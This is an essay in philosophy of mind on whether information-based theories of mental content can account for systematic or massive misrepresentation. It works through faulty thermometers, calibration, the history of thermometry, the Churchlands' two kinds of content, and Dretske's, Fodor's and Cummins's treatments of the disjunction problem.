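# Can information-based theories of mental content account for systematic or massive misrepresentation?

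## What is representation, and what would it be to get the world wrong systematically?

In the philosophy of mind, a representation is an internal state or a sign that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. The belief that the sun is bright, for example, is about the sun and is accurate if the sun is bright. A representation's content is what it presents as being the case, or the property it attributes to a thing. Philosophers have long disagreed about why brain states appear to have content and puddles do not. According to information-based theories (also known as tracking theories), an influential family of views, a state gets its content from what it varies with, what causes it or what it carries information about, under conditions that each theory specifies. Such theories have always had trouble explaining error. If a state is about whatever it varies with, it is hard to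 see how it could sometimes be wrong about that thing, and much harder to see how it could always be wrong.

Philosophers often use a thermometer to introduce representation. Ryder's *Problems of representation II* (2009) describes an alcohol thermometer whose column stands at 3.5 centimetres when the surrounding air is at 10 °C. The height of the column is the representation. Its content is that the air is at 10 °C, and it is accurate if that is true. The content has two parts, a property (being at 10 °C) and the thing it is attributed to (the air). The thing can change while the property stays the same. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the philosopher Fred Dretske point out that a thermometer represents the temperature of whatever medium it is in. In a bath, the same column height would therefore attribute 10 °C to the water.

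Suppose that some of the alcohol has leaked out through a small hole in the glass, and that the column stands at 3.5 centimetres when the air is at 12 °C. Most people would say that the thermometer misrepresents the temperature. They can say this only if the column still means 10 °C, because the error is the mismatch between that content and the actual temperature. If the leak had changed the content to 12 °C, the reading would have been true.

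A thermometer is an attractive model because nothing about it is mysterious. Ryder explains that to naturalise mental content is to say which natural, scientifically accessible facts give a judgement the content it has. In a thermometer, the promising fact is covariation, a regular dependence between the states of one thing and the states of another. Heat expands the alcohol and the column rises, whatever anyone believes. A phone likewise measures the strength of the local signal, and hearing may be a device that measures loudness, pitch and timbre. Ryder extends the comparison to recognition, suggesting that identifying a tuba could be like a light that comes on after many measurements, much as an airport gate beeps at metal.

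Ryder allows that a thermometer may represent nothing and that only the person reading it does. But the person can read the column only because its height depends so closely on the temperature, and the theorist hopes to explain mental content by the same kind of dependence. If the reader's brain states had content only because something else interpreted them, the interpreter's states would need an interpreter too, and so on without end. Some states, it seems, must have content that doesn't come from a reader, and a brain has no printed scale, as a thermometer does, to show what its states represent.

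### From knowledge to content

The thermometer entered this literature as a model of knowledge. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, Armstrong (1973) tried to stop an old regress. If knowing something takes good reasons, and one has to know those reasons too, the demand for reasons never ends. He argued that some beliefs count as knowledge because of a natural relation between the belief and the situation that makes it true, whether or not the believer can offer reasons. Such a belief is related to the facts as a good thermometer's reading is related to the temperature.

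Causation alone would not be enough for the relation. Armstrong imagines a person so deranged and hypersensitive that almost any strong stimulus makes them believe a certain sort of sound is nearby. One day the stimulus happens to be that sort of sound. The belief it causes is true but is not knowledge, because almost any other strong stimulus would have produced the same belief. A thermometer stuck at 10 °C has the same defect even when the temperature is 10 °C.

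Armstrong used this kind of relation to explain what turns a belief into knowledge, taking for granted that the belief has some content. Dennis Stampe, in a 1977 paper on the causal theory of representation, and Dretske, in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), used it more ambitiously, to explain where the content comes from. Godfrey-Smith (1989), in *Misinformation*, credits the approach largely to Stampe, Dretske and Berent Enç, all at the University of Wisconsin, and counts Jerry Fodor and Robert Stalnaker among the later converts. He adds that error has been the theory's most persistent problem.

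Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives an exact definition. Let r be a signal, s its source, and k whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Then r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, while P(s is F, given k alone) < 1.

The dependence behind these probabilities has to be lawful. Dretske's example is a thermometer in a room at 72 °F. It carries information about that room because it would not read 72 °F unless the room were at that temperature. Its reading does not depend in this way on another room that happens to be at 72 °F, so it carries no information about that room. Even a simple instrument therefore has some degree of aboutness, since it is tied to one thing and not to another just like it. Information of this kind exists whether or not anyone notices it, and Dretske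 thought it "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured".

A relation that holds only when a belief is true suits a theory of knowledge, because nobody can know that the room is hot unless it is hot. The same relation creates a problem for a theory of content, because false beliefs have content just as true ones do. Dretske fully accepts this, writing that if beliefs are internal representations, they "must be capable of misrepresenting how things stand". A theory that builds content out of a relation that guarantees truth must therefore explain in some other way how beliefs can be false.

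### Signs that cannot be false

The difficulty goes back to a distinction that Grice (1957) drew in *Meaning* between two uses of the verb "to mean". He called one of them natural meaning, and his examples include "Those spots mean measles". If the patient turns out not to have had measles, no one can consistently say that the spots meant measles.

He contrasted this with the three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. A passenger can go on to say that the bus isn't full and that the conductor has made a mistake, without changing what the rings meant. Other tests separate the two uses in the same way. We can put the bell's message in quotation marks, and we can say that the conductor meant something by the rings, or at least should have, but neither makes sense for the spots.

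Covariation yields natural meaning, and neither natural meaning nor information in Dretske's sense can be false. A signal carries the information that s is F only if s is F. False information, he remarks, is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Feser (2010) retells Dretske's example of a malfunctioning doorbell. When a fault sets off the bell, the ringing does not naturally mean that someone has pressed the button, because a natural sign stands for whatever actually produces it. The same reasoning applies to the leaking thermometer. If holes in the glass are a real possibility, a column at 3.5 centimetres never naturally meant that the air was at 10 °C. At most it meant that the air was at 10 °C and the glass was sound, or that the air was at 12 °C and the glass had a hole of a certain size, or that some other combination of temperature and damage had brought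 the column to that height. On that reading, the thermometer has not misrepresented the temperature. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Dropping the requirement that information be true does not help much here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap dropped it in 1952, when they proposed a measure on which a false sentence can be highly informative, while Luciano Floridi has since argued that only what is true counts as information. But Bar-Hillel and Carnap were measuring sentences, which already have meanings, and the naturalist wants to know how anything comes to have a meaning in the first place.

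Grice's own account of the bell doesn't help either, for a similar reason. Very roughly, he held that a person means something by a signal when they intend it to produce a belief in an audience, partly through the audience's recognising that intention. This may well be right about bells and words, but it explains their content by appealing to intentions and beliefs, which are mental states that already have content.

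A thermometer with a printed scale falls on both sides of Grice's distinction. The bare column is like the spots, while the numbers beside it are like the rings, since people put them there by comparing the column with a standard (calibration) and can put them in the wrong place. The open question is what a mind has in place of the numbers. Adams and Maher's essay on the philosopher John Haugeland opens with an epigraph that contrasts recognising something with merely responding to it. One can misrecognise a thing, but a response simply occurs, and one can equally well take it as a response to any of several things that were present.

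### Four faulty thermometers

Thermometers give wrong readings for different reasons, and the differences matter. Suppose the alcohol thermometer from earlier is hanging on a garden wall, this time with its glass intact.

Suppose someone pinches a thermometer's bulb for a minute on a 10 °C morning, and the column climbs to the 25 mark. An hour later it is back at 10. The reading of 25 is an isolated error in a long run of accurate readings.

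Suppose next that the sun falls directly on the bulb for two hours each afternoon, and that the thermometer then reads six degrees too high. The error is predictable, but it occurs only in special circumstances, and the readings are right the rest of the time.

In a third garden, the thermometer's number plate has slipped down, so every reading is five degrees too high. Air at 10 °C gives a reading of 15, and air at 20 °C gives 25. Although every reading is false, the alcohol responds to the air as well as it ever did, and anyone who knows about the slip can recover the temperature by subtracting five. Errors can also follow other rules. If a plate that runs from 0 to 40 hangs upside down, the thermometer gives low readings on warm days and high readings on cold days, and is correct only when the air is at 20 °C.

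The last instrument has an air bubble in its bulb, and its maker left the top of the tube open. It hangs in a cellar where the temperature hardly changes. When atmospheric pressure rises, the outside air pushes the column down and compresses the bubble; when the pressure falls, the column climbs. The instrument could therefore serve as a crude barometer, but its plate is marked in degrees, and its readings match the temperature only by luck.

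Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, makes similar distinctions using the SAT, an exam that American colleges use in admissions. A computer might misgrade a paper once, which corresponds to the pinched bulb and, in perception, to a hallucination. The test might distort the scores of candidates whose first language is not English, which corresponds to the afternoon sun and to an illusion. A test with either fault can still be sound on the whole. But a test can also give the same candidate much the same score on every sitting and still fail to measure scholastic aptitude, because it actually measures something else, such as hours of preparation or parental income. Statisticians call such a test reliable but not valid.

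Mendelovici calls the mental counterpart reliable misrepresentation, "getting things wrong in the same way all the time". A representation reliably misrepresents when it attributes a property to things, most or all of those things lack the property, and the same kinds of circumstances would produce the same false attribution again. Her leading example is colour. If it turns out that nothing is really coloured, then every experience of a tomato as red is false in the same way. She argues that information-based theories have great difficulty allowing for such a case.

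Both the slipped plate and the bubble thermometer fit her description. They differ in what the column follows, since with the slipped plate it follows the right quantity and only the values are off. But if we take the readings on the slipped plate one at a time, each goes with the wrong thing too, because the column reaches the 15 mark when, and only when, the air is at 10 °C. Systematic misrepresentation is the broader term, for any error that follows a rule, such as a constant offset or a regular swap of values. The error caused by the afternoon sun also follows a rule, but it leaves plenty of true readings that show what the 15 mark is supposed to mean, while the slipped plate leaves none.

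### One bad instrument or a whole bad station

The errors so far have come from a single instrument. If a weather station has a slipped thermometer but a sound barometer, rain gauge and wind vane, its record will be systematically wrong about temperature and right about everything else it measures. Similarly, a person's colour experience could be false of every tomato on a stall while the person was right about their shape, number and price.

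A thinker massively misrepresents the world when most of their representations, on many subjects, are false. The traditional example is the victim of Descartes's demon, an imagined deceiver who supplies a person with a wholly false world. A weather station in this condition would have almost no working instruments. Their faults need not share a pattern. The thermometer may be five degrees out, the vane rusted in place and the rain gauge erratic. So massive error does not require systematic error, and a single systematic error is far from massive. Someone with one bad instrument can also check it against the others, while someone whose instruments are nearly all faulty has little to check them against.

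Being wrong about the world is also different from being wrong about what one thinks. Ryder requires that a theory of content not make people radically mistaken, as a rule, about the contents of their own or other people's mental states. Without some such condition, he notes, a theory could assign every mental state the content that Bozo is a clown and imply that everyone who thought otherwise was mistaken. The condition still allows people to be wrong about the world, since a person could know that she was seeing something as red even if nothing in the world was red.

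On an information-based theory, a mental state has its content because of what it covaries with. A state that is wrong in the same way every time also covaries with something, perhaps as regularly as any accurate state does, so the theory has to explain what makes it an error.

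## How does calibration decide what a reading means?

The thermometer with the slipped number plate shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Let T be the temperature of the air in degrees Celsius, and r the number beside the top of the column. Then

r = T + 5

at every temperature, and by the Celsius convention every reading is false by five degrees. But suppose that a reading means whatever temperature it covaries with. Since the column stands at the 25 mark exactly when the air is at 20 °C, "25" would then mean 20 °C, the other marks would shift in the same way, and no reading would ever be false. The two verdicts agree about the glass, the alcohol and the weather. They disagree about what the numeral means, and nothing in the equation settles that.

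Rochford (2013), in *Agent and Environment*, compares people with measuring devices to explain calibration. Each state of a device is paired with a condition it is supposed to indicate and with the set of all situations in which the device, as it actually works, could be in that state. The state is perfectly calibrated if the condition holds in every one of those situations. On the slipped plate, the 25 mark is supposed to indicate air at 25 °C, but the column reaches it only when the air is at 20 °C, so the condition holds in none of the situations.

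The marks can still stand in the right relations to one another. The 25 and 30 marks are supposed to indicate temperatures five degrees apart, and the temperatures at which the thermometer reaches them, 20 °C and 25 °C, are five degrees apart. Rochford calls this good relative calibration. He points out that a misplaced "0" on an otherwise good thermometer leaves relative calibration intact, and he compares the result to a set of beliefs that fit together well but are inaccurate. Someone who consulted only the thermometer's record would find cold nights, warm afternoons and a plausible summer, and would have no reason to suspect the plate.

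### Errors that new labels can repair

An offset is a reversible distortion because we can use a rule to recover the temperature from the reading. The distortion from the upside-down plate is also reversible, since subtracting the reading from 40 gives the temperature. In both cases, new labels would make the instrument as good as any other.

A thermometer whose tube opens into a small reservoir at the 30 mark is accurate up to 30 °C. Above that, the extra alcohol spills into the reservoir and the column stops rising, so air at 30, 33 or 41 °C gives the same reading. The instrument is saturated, and the distortion is irreversible because no rule can recover the temperature from that reading alone. If the owner painted "30 or above" beside the top mark, the reading would always be true, but it still wouldn't distinguish 33 from 41 °C.

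If a theory determines content by covariation, the saturated mark means "30 or above" even if the owner hasn't painted that label on it. This thermometer therefore never errs either, and is only less specific than a better one. The offset doesn't even make the thermometer less specific, because the slipped thermometer distinguishes temperatures as finely as a sound one. Statistical measures of information also fail to detect the offset. Yet most people would call the offset the clearer case of error.

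Letting accuracy come in degrees doesn't settle what a reading means, because to say how far off a reading is, one must already know what value it assigns. Pollon, in *The Measure Of Meaning*, argues that causal theories of content have trouble with misrepresentation because they assume that a concept either applies to a thing or doesn't. He thinks applying a concept is more like measuring, which can be more or less accurate. This seems right about thermometers, since a reading of 25 describes air at 24 °C better than air at 5 °C. But on the slipped plate, the error is five degrees if "25" means 25 °C and zero if it means 20 °C.

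### Three places to look for a second standard

An offset counts as an error only if something other than the covariation connects the 25 mark with 25 °C. The obvious candidate is the convention that the maker followed. On the scale that the astronomer Anders Celsius proposed in 1742, for example, water boiled at 0 and froze at 100; others later reversed it. A thermometer that reads 80 in a room at 20 °C is therefore correct by his convention and wrong by the modern one. But a maker who prints a plate badly does not change what "25 °C" means, because the phrase belongs to a wider practice of talking about temperature. And a convention, like the meaning of Grice's bus bell, depends on minds whose states already have content.

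Comparing the thermometer with a second one does not provide a standard that is independent of people, because the comparison reveals a conflict only if both sets of numerals already mean degrees Celsius. Suppose a neighbour's thermometer reads 20 whenever this one reads 25. If both scales are in Celsius, at least one thermometer is wrong, although the comparison does not show which, and two thermometers with the same printing fault would agree. But if each reading means what it covaries with, then "25" on this thermometer and "20" on the neighbour's both mean that the air is at 20 °C, and the two have never disagreed.

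The remaining candidate is the use somebody makes of the reading. Suppose a gardener wires the slipped thermometer to a greenhouse heater, which comes on whenever the reading falls below 25. The gardener grows orchids that need 25 °C. The greenhouse settles at 20 °C, the orchids suffer, and we would naturally say that the heater is responding to false readings. Suppose instead that the gardener grows lettuces and found the setting by trial and error, turning it up until the lettuces did well, which happened at 20 °C. In this greenhouse, the 25 mark does the job that a signal for 20 °C should do.

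The way the reading is used therefore supports one content in the first greenhouse and another in the second, regardless of the printed numbers, which makes use attractive as a model for brains. But the difference between the greenhouses comes from what the gardener was trying to grow. Theories that appeal to biological function are meant to supply such purposes without a gardener. The lettuces also show a limitation of appealing to use, because an offset no longer counts as an error once everything that depends on the reading has adjusted to it.

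### How thermometry began without a thermometer

Whoever made the first thermometer had no other thermometer to check it against. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, reconstructs in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how investigators started from the sense of warmth. They came to place some trust in the thermoscope, a sealed tube of liquid with no numbers on it, because its column generally rose when things felt hotter. Later they trusted it enough to correct their senses by it. If a person moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The column stands at a single height in that bowl, so people concluded that the hands were wrong.

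A thermoscope also helps in finding fixed points, the repeatable events that anchor a scale. If the column reaches the same height in melting ice on many days, that is some evidence that ice always melts at the same temperature, and it doesn't require a single number. Boiling water was a less reliable fixed point. In the eighteenth century the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc removed the air from water and heated it well past its usual boiling point without its boiling. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended placing the thermometer in the steam, where the temperature was steadier.

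With the fixed points at 0 and 100, makers divided the tube between them into equal parts. Thermometers with different liquids then disagreed. NYU lecture slides on Chang's book give these figures for three instruments in the same conditions:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The makers calibrated the water and mercury columns to agree at the top and bottom of the scale. In between, water reads 26 where mercury reads 50. Over most of the range this distortion is reversible, so a reader with the table could convert from one liquid to the other. Near freezing it can't be reversed, because cold water contracts as it warms and then expands, so the column reaches the same height at two different temperatures.

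Equal divisions would be correct for a liquid that expanded evenly with temperature. But to find out which liquid does, an investigator would have to compare its volume with the true temperature, which could be measured only through the volume of some such liquid. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" because it concerns a law connecting what one observes with what one wants to measure).

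The slides list several attitudes to the disagreement. An operationalist holds that each type of thermometer defines its own standard of temperature, so none of the three is wrong. A conventionalist picks one type as the standard, either arbitrarily or because it makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist holds that temperature is an objective property and that only one of the instruments can be measuring it correctly. A theorist who says that every reading means just what it covaries with is close to the operationalist. On this view, the mercury reading of 25 and the water reading of 5 are two names for one condition. To count either reading as an error, the theorist must add something like the realist's objective property or the conventionalist's chosen standard.

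Henri Victor Regnault, a French physicist, made progress in the 1840s without solving the problem first. He tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied their construction. Regnault called this test comparability, and Chang traces it to the assumption that a real physical quantity has no more than one value in a given situation. If thermometers of one type give different values for the same bath of oil, they cannot all be right. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 °C of one another even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities.

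This was a good reason to prefer air, but it didn't show that air thermometers were correct. If air expanded unevenly, but in the same way at every density, Regnault's instruments would have agreed on false values. According to further NYU slides, he did not establish that air expands in proportion to temperature, and his comparisons went up only to about 340 °C. His test detects errors that vary from one instrument to the next, but it doesn't detect an error that they all share, such as a slipped plate in every air thermometer in Paris.

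Agreement between instruments of different kinds is stronger evidence. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. His conversion to the Fahrenheit scale put the melting point of silver at about 4,700 °F, when it is near 1,760 °F. His critics used other methods, such as air thermometers and the time a hot body took to cool. Chang, quoted in the slides, judged that each of these standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". A clay cylinder, a volume of air and a cooling piece of metal have few faults in common, so several of them would agree on a false value only by coincidence.

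The slipped plate is now easy to detect, because the thermometer reads 5 in melting ice instead of 0. The test works because people have agreed to call the temperature of melting ice 0 °C and because they take every thermometer to be measuring the same thing. Without the second assumption, Regnault would have found only that different thermometers respond differently to their surroundings, and he would have had no disagreement to investigate.

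### The Churchlands' two kinds of content

In *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979), Paul Churchland argues that surrounding assumptions of this sort fix meaning. His argument relies on a thought experiment that Carrillo Canán and Vásquez Recinos (2006) describe in detail in *Qualia and Meaning*. It involves people much like us whose eyes respond only to far infrared light and who cannot feel heat or cold on their skin. They see temperature. To them the world presumably looks much as it does to us in a black-and-white infrared photograph, with hot things whitish and cold things dark. They speak English without the colour words, and their children learn "hot" and "cold" as reports of what they see.

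Churchland argues that these people mean hot by "hot", because they say the same things about fires, ice and food as we do and are right about as often. If the sensation behind a word fixed its meaning, we would have to translate their "hot" as "white" and their "cold" as "black". They would then believe that food keeps better in black places, and nearly everything they said about temperature would be false, which Churchland thinks absurd. He concludes that observation words get their meaning from "the network of sentences containing them", the sentences their users accept, and that sensations only prompt people to apply the words.

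Paul and Patricia Churchland distinguished two kinds of content, calibrational and translational, in *Functionalism, Qualia and Intentionality* (1981) and *Stalking the Wild Epistemic Engine* (1983). A state's calibrational content is what the state in fact indicates about the environment, and we find it as we would find out what an unlabelled gauge was measuring. Its translational content depends on its place in a network of beliefs, and we find it by looking for the sentence of our own that has a corresponding place. The 1983 paper argues that calibrational content is needed. As Marras (1985) reports in *The Churchlands on Methodological Solipsism and Computational Psychology*, it accused psychologists who describe the mind purely by its internal workings of being unable to say how an organism is connected to the world. Marras replied that such psychologists can still appeal to content,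 as long as they mean "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker. His reply therefore leaves the connection to the world to be explained by something else.

The two contents can differ, and then a whole population can be wrong in the same way. In the late eighteenth century, many scientists held that heat was an invisible fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. Children in a village might learn this theory along with their first words for warmth. When they touch a hot kettle, they judge that it is full of caloric as quickly as anyone else judges that it's hot, without first feeling something and inferring that caloric is present. The state behind the judgement covaries with the average kinetic energy of the kettle's molecules, and that energy is its calibrational content. Its translational content is that the kettle contains a great deal of caloric.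 Since caloric doesn't exist, every such judgement is false. The villagers won't discover the error by comparing their judgements, and it does them no harm, because whatever they judge to be full of caloric is in fact hot enough to burn them.

Churchland's own argument can be used against this description. He rejected the translation of "hot" as "white" because it made his infrared people wrong about almost everything to do with temperature. By the same reasoning, we could translate the villagers' "caloric" as "heat". Their reports about kettles would then be true, and their mistake would be in their theory of what heat is, not in what they perceive.

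The best reply appeals to the rest of what the villagers believe. The infrared people's sentences about temperature match ours almost one for one, so translating their "hot" as our "hot" attributes no extra error to them. The villagers, however, believe that caloric is a substance, that its particles repel one another, and that a body expands when caloric pushes its parts apart. Those beliefs are all false if "caloric" means heat, and the beliefs about kettles are false if it means a fluid. Either way, a translator must attribute a good deal of error to the villagers, and the more closely their everyday judgements depend on the fluid theory, the stronger the case that some of that error is in perception. This seems enough to show that a population could misperceive systematically, though it does not sharply distinguish misperceiving a thing from perceiving it correctly with a bad theory in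 mind.

Carrillo Canán and Vásquez Recinos argue, against Churchland, that sensation contributes something to meaning. A person who says "come close to me because you are warm" usually wants to feel warm. One of Churchland's infrared people could say it only for some other reason, such as fear of dying of cold. They conclude that the sentence means something different when each speaker says it, and that the feeling accounts for the difference. A defender of Churchland can answer that the speakers differ only in what they want. Both ascribe the same property to the other person, and they need to agree about that property for either request to make sense. This answer is plausible for "warm", but less so for a phrase like "feel warm", which is about the sensation itself.

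The more serious worry for an information-based theory is where the error comes from. Covariation supplies only the calibrational content, and the kettle always has the energy that the villagers' state indicates. The falsehood comes from the network, so a theory that explains systematic error in this way relies on a non-informational part to allow for error. A network alone doesn't guarantee that error is possible. Suppose that the villagers used slipped thermometers and also believed that water freezes at 5 and boils at 105. Their beliefs would fit their readings perfectly, and we should translate their "25" as "20 °C" and say that they had a different scale. Because an offset that runs through the whole network is not an error, the villagers can be wrong by five degrees only if they have some belief about temperature that hasn't moved with the plate, such as the belief that ice melts at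 0.

### Who calibrates an organism?

People who can talk have other people to calibrate them. Rochford describes a man who grew up in Australia and learned to estimate the temperature in Celsius from how the air felt. He later moved to the United States and learned to do it in Fahrenheit. One autumn day he judges that it is about 55 °F, then that it is about 13 °C, and so learns roughly how the two scales are related. If he were falling ill and the air felt warmer to him than it should, both estimates would be too high, but he might still get the relation right, so comparing them would not reveal the illness. Each estimate would be wrong because he learned the scales from people who were using them for actual temperatures, and his estimates would no longer match that use.

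An animal without language has no such teachers, but its senses can check one another, as different kinds of thermometer can. Experiments in which people wear distorting goggles suggest that human senses adjust to each other. This adjustment helps when one sense is faulty, but the two senses may end up agreeing on a wrong reading.

Natural selection is the usual candidate for the calibrator when no person does the calibrating. Patricia Churchland begins *Neurophilosophy* with the earliest animals that had excitable cells. She writes that those whose cells carried information about conditions outside the body had an advantage over those that moved regardless of their surroundings. An animal that flees when there is no predator and feeds at random will soon be eaten by one that does better. Selection does compare an animal's states with the world, in the sense that animals with badly adjusted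 states tend to leave fewer descendants.

Selection acts on an animal's readings only through what the animal does. Consider a lizard that basks until some internal state reaches a certain level and then moves into the shade. In its ancestors, that level corresponded to a body temperature of 35 °C, which suited them. Now a mutation shifts the sensor, so that the state reaches the same level at 30 °C. The mutant leaves the sun too early, digests its food slowly and has fewer young. There is a good case that its state is false, because the lizard responds as it does only because that level once corresponded to 35 °C. But if a second mutation raises the level at which the lizard moves, its descendants will again leave the sun at 35 °C and do as well as their ancestors did. After a few thousand generations, it is hard to find anything that would make them all wrong about their temperature by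 five degrees.

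## How do causal and functional theories make room for an occasional error?

An occasional error should be much easier to explain than an offset that a whole lizard has adjusted to. In Jerry Fodor's standard example, someone sees a horse on a dark night and takes it for a cow. Let COW be the brain state that occurs when she thinks a cow is in front of her. She knows cows well and is nearly always right about them, so there are many true uses of COW to contrast with this false one.

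On Dretske's 1981 definition, however, there is no false use here, because a signal carries only information to which it gives a probability of 1. Suppose that cows are behind 98 in every 100 occurrences of COW and that horses on dark nights are behind the other two. Then

P(there is a cow, given COW) = 0.98

P(there is a cow or a horse on a dark night, given COW) = 1.

Because the first probability is less than 1, COW does not carry the information that there is a cow, even on the 98 occasions when there is one. It carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse on a dark night. If that is also its content, her thought about the horse was true.

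In *Covariance II*, a chapter of *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Robert Cummins shows that the problem doesn't depend on the figures. To describe a mistake, we have to say that a horse produced COW and that COW means cow. But if a state means whatever reliably produces it, the first claim is evidence against the second. Misrepresentation, he writes, is "always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content". Horses rarely produce COW, but we can't dismiss them as an unreliable cause, because if we describe the horse, the distance and the darkness in enough detail, we arrive at a situation in which a horse would produce it every time.

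This is the disjunction problem again, and it also arises when nobody has made a mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a person who thinks of a dog in response has no false belief, but a causal theory must still explain why the thought isn't partly about the question. The related distality problem concerns causes along the same chain. A car's fuel gauge responds to the petrol in the tank by responding to the current in a wire, and Ryder asks why the needle should represent the petrol and not the current. Similarly, COW could represent a cow or the pattern of light that a cow produces on the retina.

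One could lower the standard and require only that COW make a cow probable. Ryder objects that no single standard works. The conditions with the highest probabilities are too specific, such as a cow close by in good light, and a lower standard starts to include horses again. The right standard also varies with what is being judged, such as temperature or anger, so a theorist would have to know what a state represents before choosing one. Some theories compare probabilities instead, and Roche and Sober examine a large family of them in *Disjunction and Distality*. The best-known repairs restrict which causes determine content.

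### Learning periods and ideal conditions

In 1981 Dretske kept the requirement of certainty but applied it only to the period when a person acquires a concept. Suppose a teacher shows a child cows in daylight, at close range, and keeps horses away. By the end of the lessons, COW responds to cows and has the function of carrying the information that a cow is there. Its content is fixed, and if a horse sets it off the following week, the child has made a mistake.

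Fodor's main objection was that a horse could have appeared in the dark on the last evening of the lessons. It would have set off COW, just as one did a week later. The lessons therefore left the child with a state that responds to cows and to horses on dark nights, and it was only luck that no such horse turned up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, the reply that the teacher meant the child to learn about cows presupposes mental content, because it relies on the teacher's intentions. Fodor also doubted that learning ever clearly stops. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on a correct use, and there is no clear point at which their mistakes stop affecting its meaning.

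A better answer is that the child would have discovered her mistake even without a teacher. If she had tried to milk the horse, she would have failed, and COW might gradually have stopped responding to horses. This is a promising way to defend a learning period, but it changes the theory, because the content now depends partly on what happens when the child acts on the state, not just on what causes it.

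Jesse Prinz avoids Fodor's objection in another way, by counting only the things that actually caused someone to acquire a concept toward its content. Ryder gives the example of a person who learned about Monarch butterflies from Monarchs and had never seen the similar-looking Viceroys. On Prinz's view, her concept excludes Viceroys, even though one would have fooled her. His view helps explain occasional mistakes, but it can't exclude anything that was always present while she was learning the concept, such as good light or the stimulation of her retina.

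Ideal-conditions theories drop the learning period and define a state's content as whatever would cause it if everything were going well. The idea goes back to Stampe's 1977 paper. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years of growth, even if the tree is really thirteen because it failed to add a ring after a bad summer. Michael Tye later proposed a similar account of sensory experience, on which an experience represents whatever it would covary with under optimal conditions. Darkness is a poor condition for recognising animals, so the horse that causes COW in the dark doesn't count towards its content, and neither does a dose of LSD or an electrode in the brain that causes it.

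It is hard to say which conditions are ideal without already knowing what the state represents. Ryder points out that good light helps people recognise a tuba but prevents them from recognising a star. Cummins adds that a person will recognise a cat only if she attends properly and draws the right inferences from what she knows. A list of ideal conditions that included correct inferences and knowledge would assume what the theory is supposed to explain.

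Fodor had two further objections. First, if only cows produce COW in good light, COW could mean either cow or cow-in-good-light. Second, even if COW means cow when the light is good, the theorist has to explain why it still means cow after dark, when horses produce it too, since its content could equally change after dark. Most people would reply by appealing to function, saying that daylight is when COW does what it is for.

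### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, does not rely on a learning period or on ideal conditions. He compared the causal connections themselves. Suppose that both mice and shrews produce a state, MOUSE, in someone who can't tell them apart. On Fodor's theory, MOUSE means mouse if it is a law that mice cause MOUSE and if anything else that causes it does so only because mice do. Two conditional statements express this dependence:

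(a) If mice didn't cause MOUSE, shrews wouldn't cause it either.

(b) If shrews didn't cause MOUSE, mice wouldn't cause it either.

Fodor needs the connection between shrews and MOUSE to depend on the connection between mice and MOUSE, but not the reverse. Shrews cause MOUSE because they look like mice. If the look of a mouse no longer produced MOUSE, a shrew could not produce it by looking like a mouse. But if the person learned to tell the two apart, shrews would stop causing MOUSE and mice would still cause it. A state that meant "mouse or shrew" would have two independent connections, and losing either would not affect the other.

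Fodor also required the dependence to hold at a single time, so that if the connection with mice broke now, the connection with shrews would break at the same moment. Without this requirement, Pavlov's dogs would be a counterexample, since a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, yet salivation is not a thought about food.

Cummins argues that (a) and (b) come out as Fodor wants only if we imagine a different change in each case. Mice and shrews both work through a mousey look, which then produces MOUSE, so there are three links that could break:

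| Broken link | Do mice still cause MOUSE? | Do shrews still cause MOUSE? |
|---|---|---|
| From the mousey look to MOUSE | No | No |
| From mice to the mousey look | No | Yes |
| From shrews to the mousey look | Yes | No |

To make (a) true, Fodor has to imagine that the look no longer produces MOUSE. If mice had caught a disfiguring disease instead, shrews would still produce MOUSE, and (a) would be false. To make (b) false, he has to imagine that shrews no longer have the look. Cummins admits that he has no decisive reply if Fodor simply stipulates which change to consider in each case. But he objects that a theory this contrived may match our judgements about content without explaining them. That seems fair, unless a defender can find a reason for choosing those two changes besides the fact that they give the right answer.

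In another of Cummins's examples, a tribe needs a mouse for a potion, but nobody has seen one for generations because mice have become so rare. The children practise on shrews instead. One girl, Broomhilda, has a state that only shrews have ever set off, but Cummins thinks it means mouse because the training is for catching mice. If he is right, she has been wrong every time she has used it to identify an animal. But the state's connection with mice depends on the shrews she trained on as much as its connection with shrews depends on the tribe's need for mice. On Fodor's theory, the state would therefore mean "mouse or shrew", and she would never have been wrong. Fodor answers that only her present dispositions matter, which leads back to the choice between broken links.

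An electrode in the right place could also produce MOUSE in someone who had lost every connection with mice. In that case the electrode's effect doesn't depend on mice, and the theory assigns no content to MOUSE. Fodor replied that he was offering a sufficient condition for content, which need not apply to every representation. Ryder observes that this makes the theory much less interesting if an electrode or a blow to the head could produce almost any brain state, which seems likely.

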